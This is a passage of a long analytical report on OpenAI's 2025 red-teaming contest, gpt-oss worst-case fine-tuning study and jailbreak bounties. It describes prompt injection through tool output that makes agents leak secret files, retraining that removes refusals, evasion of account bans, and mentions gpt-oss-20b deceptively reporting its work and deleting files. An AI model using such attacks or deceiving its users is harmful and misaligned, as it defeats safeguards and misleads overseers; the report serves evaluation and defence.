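The attacks were also unreliable. When the researchers reused successful prompts at the same steps, they were 50% to 80% less effective. At one step, the success rate fell from 67% to 20% for a single repeat. Wicaksono and colleagues acknowledge that the vulnerabilities may reflect "transient execution states rather than systematic exploitable patterns".

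A separate experiment better supports their argument that developers should test the whole agent system. The team took the 15 prompts that had worked on the standalone model and inserted them into the assistant. On average, the prompts worked 57% of the time when presented as messages from a human and 40% when presented as output from a tool. The second figure may be more relevant to attacks by outsiders, who can more easily plant text on a web page than in a user's messages. Success rates at individual steps ranged from 13% to 87%, a spread that is probably too wide to be due to chance alone. A developer who tested only the standalone model could not have predicted which steps were weak.

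But this experiment doesn't support the press release's broader claim that agent systems are more vulnerable than models on their own. Many prompts that had worked on the standalone model failed inside the assistant. The press release also mentions malicious data that persists in an agent's memory, attacks that spread between agents, and validation on several models. The paper reports no measurements of persistence or spread and results for only one model, gpt-oss-20b, though the contest entry may have included other experiments.

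### Durner's reversed result

Durner's mistaken chart came from a test in which a retrieval system looked up documents to help the model answer. The chart was meant to show how a change in the set-up affected the share of requests the model did not refuse, but it used the wrong baseline and so showed the effect in reverse.

Suppose, for example, that the model complies with 40% of requests before a change and 30% afterwards, a fall of ten points. If the researcher mistakenly compares the 30% with a different test in which the model complied with 20%, the chart will show a rise of ten points, even though each measurement may be accurate.

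Durner disclosed the error himself and announced a longer technical report with the proper baseline. He also found that his original set-up could leak information in more innocuous ways, so he strengthened it and tested again. The report was to come with his exact prompts, code and the random seeds needed to repeat the runs. He says statistical tests, chosen with help from GPT-5, led him to reject other findings that had seemed significant.

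### What the judges could check

Seven judges had 16 days to assess more than 600 submissions, each of which could contain up to five findings. If only one judge had read each submission and the work had been split equally, each judge would have had about 86 submissions, or more than five a day. Someone may have screened the submissions first, but the participant's copy of the rules doesn't describe a screening process.

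The judges could probably rerun the code for a few promising entries and confirm that the model gave the reported responses. They could use the dates on Kaggle to decide which team had documented a flaw first. Notebooks for reproducing the results were optional, so for other entries the judges may have had only a write-up and data files.

The judges could have rerun Wicaksono and colleagues' attacks to confirm that they worked inside the assistant. Checking whether the same objectives would succeed on the standalone model at a second attempt would have taken longer, because it required a new experiment. An award is therefore better evidence that experts found the research original and useful than that all its results were correct.

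### The workshop and the promised report

The organisers held an online workshop in October 2025, planned for the 7th. It opened with talks by two of the judges, D. Sculley of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. Fifteen teams, including prizewinners and honourable mentions, then presented their work. Durner presented updated results and posted his slides on LinkedIn.

Unlike the bounty testers, who had to keep their findings secret, Kaggle teams could publish theirs after the deadline. Holistic AI and Durner link to entries on Kaggle, and Lin and colleagues put a technical appendix on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can therefore examine some of the research in detail and try to reproduce it on the same model.

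When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, it promised to publish a report and a set of tests from the contest. More than a year after the contest, there is no clear sign of either, although OpenAI may have posted the tests without much publicity.

The individual write-ups are only a partial substitute. The teams used different requests, model settings and definitions of success, so readers can't compare their results directly. Readers also can't easily tell which findings the judges verified. A common set of tests would have made the results easier to compare, and OpenAI could have corrected mistakes like Durner's before releasing the set.

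### Who has used the findings since

In the clearest later use of a contest entry, Ye and Cui developed their own attack into a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, with tests on more models and a fuller explanation of why it works. In that paper, they and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether the attack could make an agent send a secret file to an outsider. It succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts, depending on the model. A standard attack succeeded in 26% of attempts on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% on every other model.

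Across 1,000 attempts of this general kind, they found that their classifier could help predict which attacks would succeed. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal activity showed the least confusion about the source of the text, and 70% of the time when it showed the most. This could help developers measure the underlying weakness instead of training their models to recognise one attack at a time.

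There is less evidence that the contest changed OpenAI's models. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models built from gpt-oss that label content according to a written policy. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says that OpenAI developed them "with feedback from the open-source community". That could include contest entrants, but the phrase is too general to count as credit for the contest.

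Holistic AI says it is building this kind of agent testing into its commercial platform. The press release does not identify any customer who has used the findings or any flaw that someone has fixed because of them.

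## Did the Kaggle contest affect the decision to release gpt-oss?

The contest could not have affected the decision, because OpenAI opened it on the day it published the models and could not take them back. The main evidence behind the release was a study in which OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b to make it as dangerous as they could. The retrained model was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High capability.

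### The order of events

OpenAI planned to release its open-weight model in mid-July 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch to allow more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

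Altman announced the release at 10 a.m. Pacific time on 5 August, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the contest opened at the same time. Judging was due to end about five weeks later.

By then OpenAI had lost control of the weights. Infosecurity Magazine lists 14 platforms and tools that offered the models at launch. OpenAI had also licensed them under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute them.

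The prospect of a contest might still have made OpenAI more comfortable with the release. OpenAI cited its biology bounty as one reason for accepting the remaining risk of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. It made no such argument for gpt-oss, and neither the model card nor the study mentions the contest. The argument would have been weak because OpenAI could not patch downloaded copies.

### What the study tested

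OpenAI requires safeguards for any model it rates High, but it had no way to keep them in place on a model that anyone can alter. In practice, gpt-oss therefore had to stay below the High threshold even after an attacker had retrained it.

Earlier developers of open-weight models had often estimated the danger by reporting how frequently the released model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that a determined attacker would modify the model. They imagined an attacker who had machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, and who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

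The researchers trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour. One stage rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, with no loss of general ability.

OpenAI then trained one version of gpt-oss on biology and web browsing, and another on hacking exercises. It did not train a version for AI research, the other area in its Preparedness Framework, because gpt-oss was far below the High threshold there and OpenAI thought a little extra training was unlikely to close the gap.

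For comparison, OpenAI tested three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In the biology tests, it also used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get from a commercial model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

### The biology results

The retrained model was good at answering written questions and much worse at working out why an experiment had failed.

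| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

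A "strong individual" here is someone at the 80th percentile of the experts tested. The released model scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused all of them, so a developer who tested only that version would have missed what the model could do.

Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and did worse than o3 on the other three tests. Averaged across SecureBio's four tests, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In SecureBio's broader assessment, it was less reliable than o3 and its work had less depth.

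The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below OpenAI's High threshold, and in biology it may not have been. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. That test involves finding errors in protocols, which is a reasonable focus because a novice who can't tell why an experiment failed will probably get stuck, but it left the assessment heavily dependent on one kind of test.

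The study also provides some evidence about OpenAI's efforts to limit the model's biological knowledge. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in the training data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The reduction seems to have made little difference, but Wallace and colleagues suggest this could also mean that an attacker would gain little by putting the data back.

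### The cybersecurity results

To test cybersecurity skills, the researchers used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. The model got 12 attempts at each challenge. On the professional-level challenges, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 and was not clearly better than the original gpt-oss-120b.

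In a harder test, the model had to carry out an entire operation in each of five simulated networks. No model succeeded in any of the networks unaided. OpenAI's two accounts seem to differ on whether hints helped. The model card reports no successes even with hints, while the study implies that there were some.

Most of the failures came from the model managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with knowledge of hacking. Specialist exercises added little because the model had already had extensive training on long tasks of this kind.

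Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that with 367 attempts per challenge, the model would solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for vulnerabilities on their own computer, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection with each one.

These results probably don't show the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic, and that a more elaborate set-up might have made the model perform better. They also used only the most promising methods they could find before the release, whereas an attacker who keeps the weights can use better methods developed years later.

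### OpenAI's conclusion about High capability

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after this retraining. Nineteen days before the release, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence. Treating the two models differently is defensible because ChatGPT agent was somewhat better than earlier models and gpt-oss was not.

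Still, OpenAI could correct a mistake about ChatGPT agent after release, but not one about gpt-oss-120b. This is a good reason to require a wider safety margin for an open-weight model, but OpenAI has not published how far below the High threshold it thought gpt-oss-120b was.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies AI agents' ability to hack, to review the method. They saw an early draft of the paper, private details of the training data, and results from a similar experiment on o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with OpenAI's researchers.

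OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had labelled urgent. It gave the model more training in finding protocol errors, created TroubleshootingBench from protocols that were not available online, and updated an old virology test. It also separated cases where a model refused to answer from cases where it couldn't.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations.

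| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
| --- | --- |
| Let the model generate several attempts and use the best, in every test | It had partly done this and expected little further gain |
| Stop using ProtocolQA to judge whether a model is High | No other test gave the same information |
| Measure how much an open model adds where a closed model refuses | Closed models rarely refused the mostly harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little |

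Testing gpt-oss in combination with a commercial model would have been useful, because an attacker could use the commercial model for the harmless parts of a project and gpt-oss for the parts the commercial model refuses. OpenAI objected that its tests could not measure this risk well, so the risk remains unmeasured.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted 9 of them as adopted, although METR's own table adds up to 8. The difference may be an urgent recommendation to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which METR considered only partly addressed.

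When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, explain the reasoning behind them or describe how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check many of the scores, but not how OpenAI concluded "not High" from them.

METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also did not consider attackers who benefit from someone else's work. For example, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the improved weights.

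METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company asked for a review instead of an independent repeat of the experiment because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure. That is plausible for an experiment on this scale. Since the release, however, anyone with enough money and expertise has been able to check OpenAI's conclusion by retraining the public weights, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model.

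### Why the contest could not replace the study

Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous gpt-oss could become after hostile retraining. In the Kaggle contest, OpenAI prohibited retraining and asked how the model misbehaves as released. The study focused on gpt-oss-120b. The contest covered only gpt-oss-20b, although Weedon describes it as a challenge for both models.

A contest finding that gpt-oss-20b gives deceptive reports about its work would therefore be weak evidence of whether a criminal could use gpt-oss-120b to gain expert-level ability in biology. A model far below the High threshold can also delete a customer's files.

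Most of the contest's findings would probably not have stopped the release, even if OpenAI had held the contest beforehand. OpenAI already knew about several weaknesses and released the models anyway. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports a test of whether users could override a developer's instructions and make the model output a forbidden phrase. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, resisted 63.9% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 78.0%, and o4-mini 91.7%. OpenAI warned developers that their instructions might protect less against jailbreaks than they do with o4-mini, and noted that developers could retrain the models to be more robust.

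A contest held before the release could still have improved the model that users downloaded. OpenAI could have let entrants attack gpt-oss-20b on its own servers, then used their findings in a final round of training. With this setup, entrants could not have examined the model's internal activity.

### What the contest could still influence

According to *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, the participant's copy of the rules, the contest was meant to help shape future alignment tools and safety benchmarks.

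| Possible use | What OpenAI has documented |
| --- | --- |
| Advice to people who deploy gpt-oss | General warnings in the model card, written before the contest |
| Training of later models | No specific use of a contest finding |
| Shared safety tests | A promise to publish them, with no clear sign that it has |
| Decisions about later releases | No decision that it attributes to the contest |

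Advice to deployers is probably the easiest of these to provide. A business that learns that gpt-oss-20b may delete important files when asked to remove a certain percentage of a folder can require a person to approve deletions. This works even for copies people have already downloaded, because the business changes its own software rather than the model.

OpenAI credited the open-source community for feedback on its later gpt-oss-safeguard models, but it had used the same words about the original gpt-oss models on 5 August, before any team could have submitted a finding. The credit is therefore not evidence that the contest contributed. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to write policies for the later models to apply, which helps deployers in a different way than a list of known flaws in gpt-oss would.

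### The argument that similar models were already available

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss-120b would add little danger because other open-weight models were nearly as capable in biology. On most of the tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the original and the retrained gpt-oss-120b did significantly better than the competing models.

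The researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b but not its competitors, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the competitors could become. This strengthens OpenAI's case that gpt-oss-120b added little risk.

On the other hand, models with similar scores may not be equally dangerous. Wallace and colleagues note that models may also differ in how often they hallucinate and how easy they are to run or retrain. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. If a rival with the same score needed much more hardware, gpt-oss could give the same ability to more people.

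The baseline for judging gpt-oss-120b also changes as other models are released. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained version of gpt-oss-120b generally better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that they were competitive with the retrained version. This strengthened the case for release within weeks, although gpt-oss-120b itself had not become safer.

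A series of releases can reach High capability even if each developer can truthfully claim to have added only a little. Suppose High capability corresponds to 60 points on some test and the best open model scores 45. If each new release scores 3 points higher than the last, the fifth reaches High. Each release also raises the baseline for the next, and that baseline now includes gpt-oss-120b.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical in small steps, and say developers should therefore consider a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds beyond existing open models. OpenAI's absolute test was whether the retrained model reached High. The comparison with other open models supports the release only if it did not.

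OpenAI did not have to choose between the two tests for gpt-oss, because the model passed both. The tests could conflict if another developer released an open-weight model with High capability. An equally capable model from OpenAI would then add little to what attackers could already download, but it would fail the absolute test. Releasing it could still cause harm, for instance if it were easier to use or gave other developers a better starting point.

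Wallace and colleagues think that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach High capability. They suggest that continuing to release open-weight models safely will probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for harmful tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks.

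## How much can such a challenge prove about safeguards?

A verified universal jailbreak proves that the tested version had a serious weakness, but an unclaimed prize proves much less, because perhaps nobody tried very hard.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it would be surprising if any system had none. But the effort needed to find one varies greatly. In one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. In another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. A bounty is therefore most useful as evidence of how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak.

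### What each outcome should change

Suppose safeguards are "weak" if a skilled person could find a universal jailbreak within a few weeks, and "strong" if it would take much longer. An outsider initially thinks the two are equally likely. A bounty then attracts many capable testers, and the chance that one of them claims the prize is 60% if the safeguards are weak and 10% if they are strong (all numbers here are invented).

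If nobody claims the prize, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the safeguards are weak:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

Now suppose the testers put in little effort, so the chances of a claim fall to 20% and 3%.

| | High effort | Low effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a claim if safeguards are weak | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of a claim if safeguards are strong | 10% | 3% |
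| Probability of weak safeguards after a claim | 86% | 87% |
| Probability of weak safeguards after no claim | 31% | 45% |
| Probability of weak safeguards if the outcome stays secret | 50% | 50% |

A successful claim is strong evidence that the safeguards are weak, whether testers put in high or low effort. It isn't proof, because a brilliant or lucky tester may occasionally beat strong safeguards. Effort matters much more when nobody claims the prize. About four independent low-effort bounties without a winner would provide as much reassurance as one high-effort bounty without a winner.

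An outsider who knows that nobody won but not how hard the testers tried would reach an estimate between those for high and low effort. If both seem equally likely, the outsider's probability that the safeguards are weak falls only to 39%.

The 50% in the last row assumes that the developer would stay silent whatever happened. If the developer would instead hide every win but announce half of its unclaimed prizes, silence would be a bad sign, and the probability would rise to 59%. OpenAI has not said what its policy is, so its silence about the 2025 bounties gives outsiders no good reason to raise or lower their estimates.

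Counting successful attacks without measuring effort can be very misleading. In a month-long public contest in spring 2025, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 succeeded at almost the same rate, 2.4% and 2.5%. Participants broke GPT-4o 2,415 times and o3 349 times, and those counts alone would make o3 look about seven times as safe. But o3 joined late, and Gray Swan (2025), which ran the contest with UK AISI, reported that participants attacked it in about 14,000 chats, compared with about 100,000 for GPT-4o.

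OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, raises the same problem. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the programme had paid for only six vulnerabilities, with a recent average payout of $250. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but adds that few people may know about the programme or that OpenAI may be grading strictly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without information about the rejected reports.

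### Would skilled people try hard for $25,000?

A tester who expects to spend 100 hours on a bounty and has a 5% chance of winning $25,000 would earn $12.50 an hour on average. OpenAI promised the 2025 prizes only to whoever came first, so each strong competitor reduces that figure. Testers also give up the right to publish, which may be worth more to a researcher than the money.

However, many people enjoy attacking chatbots and will do it for very little money. Gray Swan's contest drew 1.8 million attempts with $171,800 in prizes, split among 161 people. It also had a public leaderboard, and the ten best participants won fast-tracked job interviews. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement rules out most rewards of this kind.

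In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that agreements like OpenAI's leave researchers choosing between indefinite silence and publishing a jailbreak openly. Gleave has first-hand knowledge of the system because he runs FAR.AI, which has tested models for OpenAI. The paper cites largely critical online reactions to the GPT-5.5 bounty as a possible sign that capable testers are staying away, but forum complaints don't show how many good testers declined to apply.

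A jailbreak may also be worth money to criminals. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines its novice attacker as someone with less than $30,000. A buyer with that budget could barely outbid OpenAI's 2025 prize and could not match the $50,000 OpenAI now offers. However, the finder could sell the same jailbreak to several buyers, some of them much richer. The black-market price probably matters little to the researchers OpenAI accepts, most of whom would not sell to a terrorist at any price, but it matters more for people outside the programme.

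OpenAI's vetting is an advantage here, because if testers who are better than a typical novice fail, a novice working alone should fail too. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want developers to hire testers for their proven skill. But novices can copy jailbreaks that others have posted, and far more people attack a public product than a bounty could recruit, so the testers need to be about as good as the best person who might publish a jailbreak.

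The length of a challenge also affects how much it can prove. If Anthropic had stopped its public demonstration after five days, it would have reported no winners. A longer bounty gives testers time to develop unusual ideas, and Clymer and colleagues suggest letting some testers search for months. But a long bounty is harder to interpret if the developer keeps changing the product, because early and late testers may have attacked different systems.

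### How closely does a bounty resemble a real attack?

A real attacker may not know whether the model's answer is correct. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to handle this in a test. The developer can penalise wrong submissions, let testers submit freely and see their scores, or show them the correct answer in advance. More feedback makes the test easier, so failure is more reassuring, but success is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do without feedback. Clymer and colleagues prefer the second option, with a limit on how often testers can submit. OpenAI's announcements do not mention feedback.

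Account bans pose a similar trade-off. Enforcing them makes the test more realistic but may deter testers from trying promising ideas. Kang, Pentland and colleagues (2024) warn that some researchers already fear account suspensions or legal action for testing AI systems in good faith.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer leaves testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. Testers would then still have a reason to avoid detection.

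The ten fixed questions also differ from what an attacker would need. The bounty is harder than a real attack in some ways, because an attacker could skip a difficult question, split it into parts or choose another route to the same harm. It is easier in others, because a tester does not have to work out what to ask, follow up on a confusing answer or get an experiment to work.

Fixed questions are useful because they make it possible to compare testers and versions of the product. But *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming should give priority to realistic threats. For a biology bounty, OpenAI could do this by adding requests like those a novice might make over weeks of work.

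Some dangerous conversations may not involve a jailbreak. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked for such recipes since summer 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. If those users asked without using a jailbreak, a prize for universal jailbreaks would not have covered the problem.

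### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse risk. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that safeguards adequately control the risk from a capable model. OpenAI has relied on safeguards since ChatGPT agent, so it would need evidence for the second argument.

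Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at UK AISI, describe in detail how a developer could collect that evidence. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and testers try to get answers by evading the safeguards. The developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after each hour of work. It scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards.

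The developer then calculates how much the safeguards would slow a real attacker down. If the attacker needs r answers, can use Q answers a day and spends E(r) days evading safeguards, the total time is:

r/Q + E(r)

Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and can use five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 40 days. If each answer takes an extra half-day of jailbreaking, the total rises to 140 days. If the novice instead spends ten days finding a universal jailbreak and then has no further trouble, the total is 50 days.

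Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice's chance of success after those 140 or 50 days is the same as it would have been after 40 days without safeguards. The developer combines this chance with estimates of how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage a success would do. It can then compare the expected harm with the most it is willing to accept.

A bounty that reports only whether somebody won contributes very little to this calculation. A win gives one point on one tester's curve, and only if the developer records the time. OpenAI would learn more from the full records of all its testers, including any who got four answers in the first hour and then none for a month.

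#### The chance of detection

Clymer and colleagues recommend testing account bans separately. One team keeps its access while it looks for jailbreaks, and another tries to evade the bans and identity checks. If finding a jailbreak takes 40 hours and would have triggered three bans, and replacing an account takes 20 hours, an attacker would need 100 hours in total. Experts also have to estimate the effect of illegal methods that testers can't try, such as using a stolen identity.

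A bounty could supply the number of flags per tester and the time before the system would have closed each account. These figures would fill a gap in the evidence for OpenAI's biology safeguards, because UK AISI tested them with account bans switched off. OpenAI also needs to consider how quickly it would detect someone using a copied jailbreak.

#### The speed of repair

Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all of a developer's safeguards. In their example, the developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by restricting access if necessary. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because novices need time to make progress, so one month is fast enough in the simulation. It would be far too slow if an attacker could cause great harm within days.

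The developer also has to check that the repair works. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of a successful jailbreak and giving them to different testers. This would show whether the developer had fixed the underlying weakness or just blocked one wording.

A bounty is well suited to this part of the safety case. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI thought the new programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful, much as disclosure programmes are for ordinary software. Clymer and colleagues also say a bounty could provide continuous testing after release if the developer designed it to match the rest of the evaluation. OpenAI's ongoing programme is closer to this than its 2025 bounties were, but OpenAI would still need to complete a separate evaluation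 before release.

#### What UK AISI recommends

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to first state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering and what they assume. They should then describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments and explain why all this is sufficient. UK AISI recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered, and mentions bug bounty platforms as one way to do this.

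OpenAI's bounties therefore fit into UK AISI's process as one source of evidence. But an outside tester can't give the public an independent assessment if the developer grades the work and the tester can't discuss it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a published grading standard and an appeal to an independent expert.

Even a careful safety case would involve a lot of guesswork. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also say their approach works poorly when an attacker needs only a few answers or could act too quickly for the developer to respond.

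### What NBC News found after release

In October 2025, NBC News reported an independent test of several OpenAI models in *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions*. The test used one simple jailbreak with harmful questions, including questions about explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

| Model | Share of tests in which the jailbreak worked | Covered by OpenAI's 2025 challenges? |
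| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | Yes, by the GPT-5 bounty |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | Unclear, since the bounty's scope was "GPT‑5 only" |
| o4-mini | 93% | No |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 243 of 250 (97.2%) | Only gpt-oss-20b, by the Kaggle contest |

NBC News did not report a test of ChatGPT agent, the subject of the other bounty.

The GPT-5 result is encouraging but limited. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. NBC News also tried only one jailbreak, and a determined attacker would develop one specifically for GPT-5.

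GPT-5-mini did much worse. ChatGPT switched to it when users reached their message limit, so many people who thought they were using GPT-5 would sometimes have been talking to the smaller model. An unclaimed prize would be no evidence about this weakness if the bounty excluded GPT-5-mini. Even if the bounty included it, a jailbreak that worked about half the time would have been unlikely to clear all ten questions in one pass.

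These numbers do not measure how often someone could have passed the bounty's questions. NBC News gave no separate success rate for biology. It also did not specify whether it reached the models through ChatGPT or the API, so it is unclear which of OpenAI's monitors were running.

A harmful answer may also be less useful than it looks. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Many individual steps appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions.

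NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI after the company's August call for vulnerability reports. NBC did not publish the jailbreak because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed it in several of the models. OpenAI replied that requests like those NBC made to the models violate its policies, that it constantly refines its models and that it holds vulnerability challenges to reduce the risk. OpenAI could not fix copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded, but it could still update o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

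### Why a result may not carry over

NBC News' results show how much safeguards can vary between models, even within ChatGPT. A newer model isn't necessarily safer. UK AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack in a public contest and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the difference in resistance to how much effort developers put into their defences.

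A more capable model can weaken a defence that used to work, because it may understand a disguised request that an older monitor misses. A developer that puts a new model behind an old monitor therefore needs to test the two together, even if it has already tested each separately.

Results for one topic are also weak evidence about another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that UK AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak a system for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. If a biology prize for that system had gone unclaimed, that would have been no reason to trust its other safeguards.

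OpenAI's safeguards can vary between products, so a result for one product may not hold for another. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that a system's abilities can change when a developer offers a new form of access, such as letting customers fine-tune the model. Outsiders can also discover new attacks, so a result can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing.

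In the example above, an unclaimed high-effort prize lowered the probability of weak safeguards from 50% to 31%. If the developer then updates the product, and there is an even chance that the update makes the old result irrelevant, the probability for the new version rises back to about 40%.

After an update, a successful jailbreak is more useful than an unclaimed prize because the developer can try it again. If it still works, the new version has the same weakness, and if it fails, the developer can test variations. If nobody claimed the prize, the developer has no successful jailbreak to retest, although records of the testers' near misses might help.

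### The minimum a developer should publish

For outsiders to learn much from a bounty, the developer would need to publish at least the following:

- **The outcome.** Whether anyone won, how many distinct universal jailbreaks testers found, and the most questions that any single prompt cleared.
- **The effort.** The number of active testers, their total hours and general experience, and how many worked for more than a few hours. A total of 1,000 hours could mean 100 people trying for a day or five people working for more than a month.
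- **The test.** The version of the model, the product, the monitors that were running, the dates, and any major changes during testing.
- **The rules for success.** The number of questions, the limits on retries, what feedback testers received, and how complete and accurate an answer had to be.
- **Detection.** How often the monitors flagged testers, whether bans applied, and how much work a successful tester could do before the system would have closed the account.
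- **Repair.** The time from each valid report to a confirmed fix, and whether variations still worked afterwards.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly call for public figures for each model on how frequent and severe jailbreaks are and how long developers take to fix them. They want an independent organisation to publish these figures, which would make it harder for a developer to report only its good results.

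If a developer would publish only two facts, the most helpful would probably be the outcome and the total hours participants spent. Outsiders would need both to judge whether the safeguards had held against a serious attempt.
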